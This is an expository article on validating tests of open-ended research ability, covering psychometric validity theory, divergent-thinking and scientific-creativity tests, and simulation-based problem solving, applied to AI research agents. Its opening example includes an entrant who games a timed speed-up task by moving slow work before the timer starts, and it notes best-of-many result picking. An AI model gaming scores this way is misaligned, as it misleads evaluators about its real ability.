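# Measuring Open-Ended Research Ability in Humans and in AI Research Agents

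## What a test of research ability claims to measure

A test of open-ended research ability gives a person or an AI system a limited time to work on a problem that has no single right answer and is like those researchers work on. Testers treat the score as a sign of how well the person or system would do real research. Psychologists have given people such tests for decades, usually as tests of creativity or problem solving. More recently, AI companies and outside evaluators have given them to research agents, which are AI models that use tools to plan, run and report experiments with little human help. People now cite the scores in arguments about whether AI could take over AI research.

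In a typical task, the entrant receives a training script (the program that fits a machine-learning model to its data), a computer and eight hours to make the script finish sooner while keeping the trained model as accurate as before. Another program then times the new script and computes the score. This makes the task verifiable, meaning that nobody has to judge the work.

Suppose four entrants each cut the script's recorded running time to a third. The first measured where the time went, suspected that the processor was sitting idle while data loaded, checked, and fixed it. The second had done the same job on nearly the same code a month earlier and remembered the trick. The third, an AI agent, tried sixty variants and kept the fastest without knowing why it was fastest. The fourth noticed that the timer started late and moved the slow work to before it started. All four get the same score.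 The score shows only that the timer recorded a fast run, so any statement about an entrant's research ability is an inference.

### The parts of research

How large an inference depends on what research involves. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that automate computational research, divide the work into generating ideas, reviewing literature, designing and running experiments, analysing results, drafting manuscripts and reviewing them. A list of stages like this one leaves out something researchers do at every stage, which is to give up on a line of work that is failing. With that added, and the literature folded into the choice of question, the eight-hour task compares with research roughly like this:

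| Part of research | What the eight-hour task demands |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing; the task setter chose it |
| Forming hypotheses | Some: guesses about what slows the script |
| Designing experiments | A little; the measure of success comes ready-made |
| Running experiments | A great deal |
| Interpreting results | A little; a shorter time is better, whatever the reason |
| Abandoning a failed line | Some, but a wrong turn costs an hour or two, never a year |
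| Writing up | Nothing |

Research judgment, often called research taste, is skill at choosing questions, designs and stopping points. The task hardly tests it, because the setter has already decided that a faster script is worth having, that one is possible, and how to tell when the entrant has found it. A researcher usually starts a project without knowing any of these things.

The word "agent" can obscure the gap. Ding and colleagues define an autonomous research agent as any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Under this definition, a system that only speeds up scripts could qualify.

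### Construct and criterion

Psychologists call the ability that a test is meant to measure the construct, and they distinguish it from the score. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as an attribute that we assume people have and show in their test performance. They mentioned the "ability to plan experiments" in passing as an example. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

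A criterion is a real-world outcome that the score should predict, such as later discoveries or published papers. The correlation between the score and a criterion measured later is the test's predictive validity. For some purposes, predictive validity is all a tester needs. As Cronbach and Meehl remarked, an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test score predicts something the employer does care about.

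A test of research ability is harder to validate because nobody has a criterion they fully trust. Paper counts depend on funding, field and co-authors, and colleagues can take many years to recognise a good result. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test. They imagined checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's rating, then learning that the psychiatrist had based the rating on the patient's straightening a skewed desk blotter. Counting finished manuscripts would also be a poor criterion for AI agents. Ding and colleagues point out that a manuscript may rest on a weak baseline, an unreproducible run, an invented citation or the best result picked from many attempts.

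When no criterion will do, Cronbach and Meehl's advice was to spell out a theory of the construct and test its predictions. They called the theory a nomological network: a set of statements, some of them about observable things, that link the construct to test scores, to other constructs and to behaviour. For the eight-hour task the network might include these predictions:

- Experienced researchers score higher than novices, though the two groups overlap.
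- Entrants who do well also do well on quite different research tasks.
- Scores have little to do with how recently the entrant used the particular software library in the script.
- Coaching that raises scores also improves the entrant's research outside the test.

The last of these is especially a problem for AI agents. If a developer trains an agent on hundreds of speed-up tasks, and its scores rise but the rest of its research doesn't improve, then the task was a poor measure of research ability, at least for that agent. But a prediction can fail for more than one reason. If two supposed measures of research ability are uncorrelated, either measure may be bad, or there may be no single ability behind both.

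A weak criterion is still a reasonable place to start. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into a physical theory of heat, so people stopped checking them by touch. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same pattern in intelligence testing, where psychologists first checked the tests against teachers' opinions and later trusted the tests more. People might one day trust a research test over citation counts, but it would need a comparable record of regularities.

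Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to quantify construct validity where possible. For example, a test might be meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of its reliable variance, the part of the differences between people that would repeat, has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, then 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, because the test and the puzzle may have something else in common. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variance, a range that further studies could narrow. Evaluators could make the same calculation for the eight-hour task, using a quiz on the software library and a second, unrelated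 research problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed the advice to quantify construct validity, and that for many popular measures it is unknown.

### Too narrow and too broad

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two main ways a score can mislead, and thought both occur in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that a test misses important parts of the ability. The eight-hour task has this fault because entrants never pick a question. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the ability.

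Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A good researcher who has never used the software in the script may spend three of the eight hours installing it and score low for that reason. Messick called this irrelevant difficulty. His example of the opposite, irrelevant easiness, was a sight-reading exercise for musicians in which some performers already know the piece. The entrant who remembered last month's trick has the same kind of advantage, as does an AI model whose training data included a published solution to the same task.

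Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on what the scores are claimed to show. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge and yet belong in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards had set as a goal. Similarly, someone hiring for a machine-learning laboratory can fairly treat fast coding as part of research ability, since slow coders run fewer experiments, but someone who wants to know whether an agent has good scientific ideas should treat it as contamination. The same scores may support one of these readings and not the other. Messick therefore held that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself.

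A more realistic test, with a longer time limit, a vaguer brief and a written report, covers more of research than a narrow test does. But its scores also reflect more things that may be irrelevant to research ability, such as fluent prose or a lucky choice of first experiment. Messick was similarly wary of "authentic" simulations, because people cope with a complex setting by following clues that may or may not be related to the ability being tested. In the eight-hour task, the biggest clue is the timer, which every entrant can use at any time, without penalty, to check whether the last idea worked.

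### Whether the ability has to exist

So far, validity has been a matter of accumulating evidence for an interpretation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected that approach for a simpler one. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their *Validity and Truth* defines a valid test as one for which the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. On this view, even a strong correlation with some other attribute is the wrong kind of evidence, and validation should instead trace how the attribute produces the score.

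This definition is hard to meet for research ability. "Research ability" may be a label for a dozen skills that do not correlate, so that a person can be very good at debugging and very bad at choosing problems. In that case, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores, and no test could be valid for research ability, though one might be valid for debugging. The definition also shows a weakness in correlational evidence. Scores might correlate with published output only because well-funded laboratories produce both practised test-takers and many papers.

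The drawback of this definition is that it states what would make a test valid but gives no way to find out whether a test meets it, and people who must act on scores can rarely wait for a causal theory of research. Messick's account is more usable here because it lets them say that an interpretation of a score has partial support, though the causal question is a good check on it. Both camps agree on the practical value of watching how people work through a test, which Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended. If most errors on a mathematics test come from misread questions, the test is measuring something besides mathematics. For AI agents, evaluators can read the execution trace, the log of what the agent did at each step. A trace would distinguish the agent that tried sixty variants blindly from the entrant who found the idle processor, but traces are often missing. Of the 24 working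 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had public code, but only 38 per cent came with the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run.

### Reliability and attenuation

Reliability is how far scores would repeat with other tasks, other raters or another day. An unreliable test can still measure the right thing, but its noise hides whatever relation the ability has to anything else. The standard formula for the loss, known as attenuation, is:

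observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

The formula comes from treating each score as a true part plus random error. Errors that are unrelated to each other and to the true parts add nothing to the covariance between test and criterion, but they increase the standard deviation of both. Reliability is the true part's share of the total variance, so the observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. The formula follows because a correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

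A modest correlation between a research test and a career is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because measurement error in both lowers the observed correlation. Suppose research ability truly correlates 0.5 with later research output, the test has a reliability of 0.7, and the measure of output has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32. Squaring it gives about 10 per cent of variance explained, when the true figure is 25 per cent. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.65.

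The formula can also be used to estimate the true correlation from an observed one, but the estimate depends on which reliability figure is used. Timing each entrant twice on the same script might give a reliability of 0.95, while using a different script the second time might give 0.7. Using 0.95 gives an estimate of about 0.43 instead of the correct 0.5. The correction also doesn't remove irrelevant variance that recurs across tests. For example, familiarity with a software library helps an entrant on every script that uses the library, so it makes scores more consistent but less meaningful. If fluent writing influences both test graders and paper reviewers, the observed correlation will be too high, and the correction will inflate it further.

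### From a score to a claim about automation

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers set out their interpretation as an argument, stating every step, and then look for evidence for each one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, names four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Strong evidence for one does not support the others, and doubts compound. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each inference, given the ones before it, the argument alone supports the conclusion with only about 41 per cent confidence (0.8 to the fourth power).

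In scoring, the tester turns what the agent did into a number. For the eight-hour task, the evidence that this number is sound would be repeated timings on the same hardware, a check that the trained model is still as accurate, and a review of the code for tricks. The score of the entrant who exploited the timer fails at this step, and no later step in the chain can correct it.

Generalisation is the inference from an observed score to performance on similar tasks, and it is the step in the argument that depends on reliability. An agent that triples the speed of one script may fail to speed up the next, so the evidence has to cover many scripts and repeated attempts. Readers also need to know whether the reported score is from a typical run or the best of sixty.

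Inferring research ability from success at speeding up scripts is extrapolation, and most of the difficulties above concern this step. The test does not cover some rows of the table, it lacks a criterion, and Borsboom questions whether there is one ability to find. Adding more scripts will not help, because a different kind of evidence is needed, such as a correlation between scores and later research output, or traces in which high scorers form and test explanations while low scorers guess.

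An implication is a conclusion that the tester draws from research ability and that somebody might act on, in this case that the agent could automate AI research. An agent with real research ability might still fall short of that if it needs a person to choose its questions, makes errors that take experts longer to find than doing the work themselves would have taken, or costs more to run than the staff it replaces. Evidence on those points comes from laboratories where agents and people do research together, not from a higher score on the eight-hour task.

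## Creativity tests and scientific achievement

Psychologists have spent more than sixty years comparing people's scores on open-ended problems with what they go on to achieve, which is evidence that the eight-hour task lacks. Most of that evidence comes from tests of divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open prompt. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford contrasted it with convergent thinking, in which a person reasons towards a single accepted solution. In Guilford's alternative uses task, people have a few minutes to list uses for a common object, such as a brick.

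Ellis Paul Torrance adapted Guilford's tasks for schoolchildren in Minnesota in the late 1950s. He replaced the brick with tin cans and books, which children were more likely to have at hand, and added tasks in which they improve a toy, guess what caused the scene in a picture, or turn a page of circles into drawings. His tests, now called the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, originally gave scores for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

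### Scoring five uses for a brick

Suppose someone lists the five uses below. The percentages, invented for this example, show the share of the sample that gave each answer.

| Answer | Category | People who gave it | Rare? | Added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Construction | 80% | No | 0 |
| Build a house | Construction | 60% | No | 0 |
| Hold a door open | Stopper | 40% | No | 0 |
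| Weigh down papers on a windy day | Weight | 22% | No | 1 |
| Grind it up and mix it with oil to make red paint | Pigment | 2% | Yes | 2 |

Fluency is the number of usable answers, here five. Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, here four, because the wall and the house are both construction. Raters in *Acute effects of different resistance training intensities on creative thinking* grouped brick answers this way, with doorstops and paperweights in separate categories. Raters who combined those two as "heavy things" would have given this person a three for flexibility.

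Originality measures how rare an answer is. In *Interaction effect of response medium and working memory capacity*, an answer earned one point if no more than 5 per cent of participants gave it. Only the paint answer qualifies, so the originality score is one. Elaboration measures the amount of detail. Each detail beyond the bare use earns one point, so the elaboration score is three.

The originality point depends on who else took the test. In a class that had just had a lesson on pigments, the paint answer might not earn it. Rarity is also a poor guide to quality, since using a brick as a pillow is probably a rare answer but not a good one.

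### The fluency problem

A person who writes more answers has more chances to hit on a rare one. Suppose two people are equally original per answer, with each answer having a one-in-ten chance of being rare. Someone who gives five answers can expect half a point for originality and has a 41 per cent chance of scoring at all (1 − 0.9⁵), while someone who gives twenty can expect two points and has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰).

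This is enough to produce a sizeable correlation in a whole sample. Suppose people give ten answers on average, with a standard deviation of five, and every answer has a one-in-ten chance of being rare. Fluency and originality will then correlate at about 0.47, although nobody is more original per answer than anybody else. The problem is probably worse in practice, because people tend to write down the obvious uses first, so later answers on a long list are more likely to be rare.

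*Entropic Movement Complexity Reflects Subjective Creativity Rankings of Visualized Hand Motion Trajectories* describes two corrections. The psychologist Jonathan Plucker has recommended one of them, which is to divide originality by fluency. The person in the table gets 1/5, or 20 per cent. Someone who wrote only the paint answer would get 100 per cent. Someone with three rare answers out of twenty would get 15 per cent, the lowest score of the three despite having the most rare answers.

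The other correction scores each answer by its rarity, without a cut-off. The scorer subtracts the share of the sample that gave each answer from one and averages the results, which gives (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.78 + 0.98)/5, or about 0.59. If the person had left out "build a wall", the average would have been 0.69. Under either correction, people can raise their scores by leaving out common ideas.

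In 2008, Silvia and colleagues proposed having judges rate the answers for creativity. One version of their score uses only the two answers that each person picks as their best. This removes most of the reward for writing a long list, though someone with twenty ideas still has more to pick from than someone with five. It also makes the score depend on how well people recognise which of their own ideas are good, a skill that researchers need but that isn't divergent thinking.

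Whether to correct originality scores for fluency depends on what the tester claims they measure, as Messick's example of mathematical communication suggested. Fluency contaminates a measure of how original a person's typical idea is. But if the tester is interested in the ability to come up with something original eventually, having many ideas is one way to do that, and dividing by the number of ideas removes part of what the test was meant to measure.

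### Predicting achievement

Torrance and his successors followed pupils for decades and asked them what they had accomplished. One group, tested in high school, reported after 7 years (46 people) and 12 years (251). Another, first tested in elementary school in 1958, reported after 22 years (211), 40 years (99) and 50 years (60).

The most favourable result comes from Plucker's 1999 reanalysis of Torrance's data. In his statistical model, divergent thinking and IQ together accounted for just under half of the variance in adult creative achievement, and divergent thinking contributed more than three times as much as IQ. The model corrects for measurement error, so its figures are higher than raw correlations. The 50-year follow-up by Runco and colleagues in 2010 was less encouraging for predicting scientific achievement, because test scores correlated moderately with personal creative achievements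 but not with publicly recognised ones. However, only 60 people remained in the sample, so the study could easily have missed a modest correlation with public achievement.

Pooled results are much lower than Plucker's. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Kyung Hee Kim found an average correlation of 0.22 between divergent-thinking scores and creative achievement, compared with 0.17 for IQ. *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, a newer meta-analysis by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, covers 70 studies. *S-DAT* (2025), a paper that presents an automated divergent-thinking test, reports the newer meta-analysis's result as about 3 per cent of shared variance, a correlation of roughly 0.17. If scores and achievement both follow bell curves, a correlation that size means someone in the top half on the test has about a 55 per cent chance of being in the top half on achievement.

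Only 12 of the 70 studies that Said-Metwaly and colleagues included measured achievement some time after the test. The others measured it at about the same time, so they did not test whether scores predict later achievement. Many relied on the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, on which people report what they have already done in ten artistic and scientific fields. A correlation with past achievement could arise partly because doing creative work makes people better at listing ideas.

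### One ability or several

The psychologist John Baer thinks the tests have done badly because they try to measure a general creative ability that doesn't exist. Silvia and colleagues had conceded that "the evidence for global creative ability ought to be better" after half a century, and hoped that better scoring would help. Baer replied that scoring was not the problem. He had asked expert judges to rate the creativity of things that people made in different domains, and found little correlation between a person's ratings in one domain and in another. If someone who writes an original poem is no more likely than anyone else to devise an original experiment, then no method of scoring a general creativity test will identify future scientists.

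Part of the low correlation may be noise. If judges' ratings of a single piece of work have a reliability of 0.5 as a measure of a person's ability in that domain, a true correlation of 0.4 between two domains will appear as 0.2. Correcting for this would weaken Baer's conclusion but not reverse it, since a true correlation of 0.4 still leaves 84 per cent of the variance in each domain unshared.

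In *Can Traditional Divergent Thinking Tests Be Trusted in Measuring and Predicting Real-World Creativity?* (2011), Zeng, Proctor and Salvendy also argue that the tests omit much of real-world creative work. Such work draws on expertise and involves finding a problem, producing ideas and judging which are worth pursuing, but divergent-thinking tests cover little besides producing ideas. Messick's term for this is construct underrepresentation.

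The strongest defense of these tests is that they measure potential. Beketayev and Runco, who built an automated scoring method and tried it on 250 people, recommend them for assessing "creative potentials", a more modest aim than forecasting careers. Achievement also depends on motivation, persistence, opportunity and resources, as *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* points out, so no single ability should be expected to predict it well. Kim's comparison supports this defense, because IQ predicted achievement slightly less well than divergent thinking did, and few psychologists would dismiss IQ as meaningless.

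This is a fair defence of the tests, but it makes them less useful as evidence about any particular person's research. The defence also needs to be testable, and researchers could test it. If divergent thinking is potential that circumstances hold back, it should predict achievement better among people with similar training and opportunities.

It is also unclear what the potential consists of. It seems to be more than general intelligence. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, pooled 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found a correlation of only 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. But when Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, gave people the Torrance tests together with an intelligence test and compared nine models of how the scores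 might be related, none fitted well. They had registered the models in advance, so they could not choose one afterwards to suit the results.

### Tests built for science

If creativity is specific to a domain, a test for scientists should use scientific problems. Evans, Frederiksen and Ward (1973), in *Development of Provisional Criteria for the Study of Scientific Creativity*, gave 400 college students a test of forming hypotheses to explain research findings, and could score both the number and the quality of the hypotheses reliably. Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving*, extended the idea to four tests for future psychologists:

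- **Formulating hypotheses.** Students see a result and write down possible explanations. One problem showed that average IQ rose from 84.8 among children who had weighed least at birth to 95.9 among those who had weighed most.
- **Evaluating proposals.** They criticise the design, methods or theory of short research proposals, as if teaching a class.
- **Solving methodological problems.** They suggest ways round a difficulty that a psychologist has met in planning a study.
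- **Measuring constructs.** They think of ways to observe a trait such as bigotry without using ratings or asking people about themselves.

None of the problems had a single right answer. The researchers sorted answers into categories, and four judges ranked the categories by quality and agreed closely. A scorer then only had to match each new answer to a category, and a computer calculated the scores. Each student received three quality scores (for the average answer, the highest-ranked answer, and the answer the student had marked as best) and three counts (all answers, unusual answers, and unusual answers of high quality).

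In October 1973, 3,586 applicants to graduate school each spent 25 minutes on two or three of these problems during a session of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), the American admissions tests. Frederiksen and Ward used the results to estimate how reliable a full test of six problems would be. For the number of answers, their conservative estimates of reliability ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 across the four tests. For unusual answers of high quality, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.46, because few students gave any.

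The number of answers a student wrote was largely unrelated to their quality. On the methodological problems, students who wrote more answers tended to write worse ones, perhaps because those who had solved the problem saw no reason to continue. Students who had slightly more time per problem wrote about 15 per cent more answers, of much the same quality.

Quality did not carry over well from one kind of problem to another, either. Average quality on the hypothesis test correlated only 0.06 with average quality on the methodological problems, although quality in evaluating proposals correlated 0.63 with it. Baer's argument was about differences between domains such as poetry and science, but here two abilities were nearly unrelated even within psychology. These are rough estimates (one of the correlations between counts was an impossible 1.03), but the researchers concluded that they had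 found little sign of a general ability to produce either many ideas or good ones.

The tests also overlapped only partly with the GRE. After correction for unreliability, the typical correlation with the GRE verbal score was 0.44 for quality and 0.20 for the counts.

### What the scores predicted

In April 1975, when many of the applicants would have been finishing their first year of graduate school, Frederiksen and Ward wrote to the 3,235 who had agreed to further contact. About half of those who received the questionnaire returned it, and about half of the respondents were in a graduate psychology programme. The main analysis used 251 students who had each answered three problems from one test, or only about 60 students per test.

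The researchers compared the scores with 42 facts about the students, such as their grades, department, view of their own skills, and professional activities. For the quality scores, 21 of 462 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 23. The share was slightly higher for the counts, with 37 of 504 correlations significant when chance would produce about 25.

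The pattern was clearer when the researchers averaged the correlations over the four tests. Of 126 averages involving the three counts, 26 were significant, compared with about six expected by chance. These 26 were small, between 0.13 and 0.24 in size. Students who had written more answers were more likely to have collaborated on research (0.15 to 0.19, depending on the count) and to have worked with laboratory equipment. Two of the three counts also correlated with publications, at 0.18 and 0.13. GRE scores, by contrast, predicted the quality of the department a student attended, but none correlated as high as 0.2 with any of the professional activities.

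A correlation of 0.18 accounts for 3 per cent of the variance, about what the newer meta-analysis found for tests that mostly use everyday objects such as bricks and tin cans. The correlation is weak partly because the test was short. If six problems have a reliability of 0.70, three have about 0.54, and correcting for that alone raises 0.18 to about 0.25. However, a test of potential should do well among people with similar training, and these students' training was more similar than the general population's. On this evidence, realistic scientific content did not improve prediction much.

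The criterion may have produced this result, so it is weak evidence that scientists should aim for many ideas and not worry about how good they are. The questionnaire mostly asked whether students had done things, and energetic people may both list more ideas and join more projects. Whether a first-year student is named on a paper can depend on which supervisor had a project under way. The quality of someone's hypotheses might matter only after several years, when they choose their own problems. Frederiksen and Ward called for a follow-up with complete tests and outcomes from students' professional careers.

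This result also complicates the fluency problem, because the usual corrections divide out the number of answers, which was the only predictor in this study.

### The Scientific Creative Thinking Test

*The Scientific Creative Thinking Test (SCTT)* (Beaty, Cortes and colleagues, 2026) measures some of the same skills by having people generate hypotheses, research questions and experimental designs. The research questions are a useful addition, since neither the 1978 tests nor the eight-hour task requires people to think of one. The test is for undergraduate STEM education.

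In five studies with young adults, Beaty and colleagues found that scores were reasonably stable when people retook the test, and correlated with other measures of creativity and with academic achievement. They also found measurement invariance across gender and across race and ethnicity, meaning that test items relate to the underlying ability in the same way in each group. Without invariance, a difference in scores between groups might come from the test rather than from a difference in ability.

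In the test from *Measurement and Automated Scoring of Scientific Creative Thinking*, people first learn some material and then work on realistic invention problems. Scores correlated with originality on the alternative uses task, with openness to experience (a personality trait) and with self-reported creative activities in science.

Correlations like these are convergent evidence, meaning that two supposed measures of related things agree. Such evidence is useful, and Cronbach and Meehl's network requires it. But it does not show that high scorers go on to do better research. That would take a long follow-up, which the 1978 tests lacked and which is still missing. And if Baer is right that the alternative uses task measures nothing general, a science test's agreement with it is not clearly a point in the test's favor.

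The automated scoring addresses a more practical problem, the cost of judges. Beaty and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on answers that people had rated for originality, until its scores for other answers closely matched human ratings. A school can then test thousands of students cheaply and score them all by the same standard. But if the raters tend to mistake an odd or well-written hypothesis for an original one, a model trained on their ratings will probably make the same error, and more consistently. The scores also measure only originality, so an experimental design could score well and still be unable to answer its question.

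### A creativity test with an answer key

The Remote Associates Test, which Sarnoff and Martha Mednick published in 1959, needs no judges. Each of its 30 items gives three words, and the person must find a fourth that is related to all of them. For "same", "tennis" and "head", the answer is "match". The score is the number correct in 40 minutes. The Mednicks thought of creativity as combining remote ideas into something useful, and they meant the test to capture that step.

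With an answer key, graders don't have to count rare answers or argue about categories, and test-takers don't gain by writing longer lists. Sarnoff Mednick also reported high reliability, 0.92 in one sample of students and 0.91 in another, well above the estimates for the 1978 science tests.

The Remote Associates Test covers only part of creative work. Whoever writes an item must already know the answer, so the test can't credit an idea that the writer didn't have. Someone who finds a different word that links the three cue words gets no credit. Test-takers don't have to decide whether the problem is worth solving or choose between several plausible solutions, and they can usually tell at once when they have found the right word. Worthen and Clark concluded in 1971 that the test measured sensitivity to language more than creative potential, and psychologists still disagree about whether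 it is really a test of convergent thinking.

In 2003, Bowden and Jung-Beeman published 144 problems in which the answer always forms a compound word or phrase with each of the three words, as "hole" does with "fox", "man" and "peep". Using one kind of link throughout made the scores even more consistent, but the problems challenged creativity even less.

Some tasks can be scored without judges or an answer key. The eight-hour task is scored by timing the script, and a faster script is better whatever the method. A method that the task setter never imagined can therefore get full credit, which is impossible on the Remote Associates Test. The birth-weight problem has no such measure. Poor nutrition in pregnancy, poverty and premature birth could each explain why heavier babies later had higher IQs, and someone who knows the subject has to judge which of these explanations deserve a study.

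## Simulated problems and work samples

A computer simulation can score an open-ended problem without a judge or an answer key, because the program computes the consequences of each decision. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began giving people such problems in the mid-1970s. In one, students with no special training each played the mayor of Lohhausen, a small town simulated with more than 2,000 variables. They ran the town for ten simulated years, which took ten hours.

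Dörner and Funke (2017) explain in *Complex Problem Solving* what makes a problem like this complex. It has many variables, and changing one changes others. The town develops whether or not the mayor acts. The mayor can see only part of the situation and has several goals that may conflict. The goals are also vague, since nobody defines what a well-run town is. Most research projects share these features.

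A smaller simulation, Tailorshop, puts people in charge of a shirt factory. They buy machines and material, hire workers, and set wages, prices and the advertising budget. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) used a version with 27 variables, ten of which the manager controlled directly. The score was the company's total assets after twelve simulated months. The participants were 137 Berlin high-school students, tested in 1990, who each ran two factories with different starting conditions. The researchers ranked the students on each run and added the two ranks.

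Total assets are easy to compare, but using them as the score assumes that the manager should maximize them. In Lohhausen, one mayor might fill the treasury while another spends the money on housing. Which of them did better depends on what a mayor should achieve, and deciding that was part of the problem. Süß and Kretzschmar concede that when goals are vague, any objective score may fail to match what the person was trying to do. Yet without a fixed goal, there is no standard way to compare people.

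### The dispute about intelligence

In the Lohhausen study, IQ did not predict who ran the simulated town well. People did better if they stayed calm and could switch easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. Early researchers in the field spoke dismissively of "test intelligence" and read the near-zero correlations with IQ as evidence of a separate ability, which Dörner called operative intelligence.

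Noise could have produced the same low correlations between success in a simulation and intelligence. Each person usually ran a simulation once, which critics called "one-item testing". If success truly correlates 0.5 with intelligence, but a single run has a reliability of 0.3 and the intelligence test 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.26 (0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.9)). In a study of 30 people, a correlation that small usually isn't statistically significant.

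The Berlin study had better measures. Scores on the two simulated factories correlated 0.67, so their total should have a reliability of about 0.80. The total correlated 0.34 with reasoning, but only 0.22 with general intelligence, which also included memory and speed. Knowledge of how the factory worked, tested before the scored runs, had a stronger correlation with success, at 0.51. Good reasoners seem to have done well mainly because they had learned more about the factory by the time the scored runs started.

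Whether that knowledge contaminates the score depends on what we claim the score measures, as Messick would have said. It belongs in a test of who can run a shirt factory, but not in a test of a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The same goes for boldness, which may help in business but isn't obviously problem-solving ability. Wittmann and Hattrup found from log files that boys tended to outscore girls on Tailorshop because they were less averse to risk and made larger changes.

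The evidence for a separate ability weakened as measurement improved. When students ran three realistic simulations (a power station, Tailorshop and a technology company), their scores on the different simulations correlated only 0.22 to 0.38. *What you see is what you (don't) get* (Greiff and Martin, 2014) cites an analysis by Süß in which the correlations between three simulations were no longer significant after he controlled for reasoning and relevant knowledge. Tailorshop scores were also less stable than intelligence scores, with a correlation over one year of 0.49, compared with 0.90 for reasoning.

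### Small linear systems

One response was to replace the single big problem with many small ones. The most widely used test of this kind is MicroDYN, which Samuel Greiff and Joachim Funke presented in 2009. *Potential for Assessing Dynamic Problem-Solving at the Beginning of Higher Education Studies* (Csapó and Molnár, 2017) describes an easy item in which a student moves two sliders, for blue and green syrup, and watches how sweet the lemonade becomes. The student has up to three minutes to explore, then up to three more to reach a given sweetness. In a hard item, three training methods affect basketball players' motivation, throwing power and exhaustion. Before trying to reach the target values, test-takers also draw a causal diagram with arrows from inputs to outputs.

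A simplified basketball item, with invented numbers, shows what the student has to find out. Let A and B be the amounts of two training methods:

change in power = 3A

change in exhaustion = 2A − B

Setting A to 1 and B to 0 raises power by 3 and exhaustion by 2. Setting A to 0 and B to 1 lowers exhaustion by 1 and does not change power. The student can now draw arrows from A to power, from A to exhaustion and from B to exhaustion. If the target is 6 more points of power with no extra exhaustion, the student should set A to 2 and B to 4.

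Psychologists call this strategy "vary one thing at a time". It works because the effects add up, so each input has the same effect whatever the others are set to. If an output drifts on its own, the student can detect this by leaving every input at zero. The labels give no clues about these effects, so knowing about basketball doesn't help.

*Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* reports a reliability of 0.70 for six MicroDYN systems. That is hardly better than the 0.67 for one Tailorshop run, but a run took about 50 minutes. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, put the time for each MicroDYN system at about five minutes, so a person could work through ten in the time of one run, which should raise the reliability to about 0.80. The MicroDYN and Tailorshop figures aren't quite comparable, since they come from different samples and methods. MicroDYN's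 advantage in reliability also may not be worth much, because its systems resemble each other so closely that someone who can do one can usually do the next.

### Reasoning and school grades

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, pooled 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between problem-solving scores and intelligence. Süß and Kretzschmar report that the correlation was 0.58 for the small systems and 0.34 for realistic simulations. So the small systems, which were supposed to show that complex problem solving is a separate ability, are closer to an intelligence test than the realistic simulations are.

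Better reliability explains only part of that gap. If small systems have a reliability of 0.80 and realistic simulations 0.67, the difference would reduce a correlation of 0.58 to about 0.53, not 0.34. Many of the older simulations were probably less reliable than that. But realistic simulations also reward knowledge of the subject, so reasoning explains less of the variation in scores.

*Problem-Solving and Intelligence* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, 2020) reports that correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for small systems to 0.72. That leaves almost half the variance unshared, so the scores could in principle predict something that intelligence tests miss.

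Researchers have mostly tested whether simulated problems measure something beyond intelligence by using them to predict school grades. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2012) found that MicroDYN scores improved the prediction of grades beyond intelligence. The improvement came entirely from the knowledge people gained by exploring, and how well they steered added nothing. Funke, Fischer and Holt point out in *When Less Is Less* (2017) that this knowledge had a correlation of 0.97 in the same study with the strategy of changing one thing at a time. The improvement may therefore come from a single strategy, which some pupils could have learned in science lessons.

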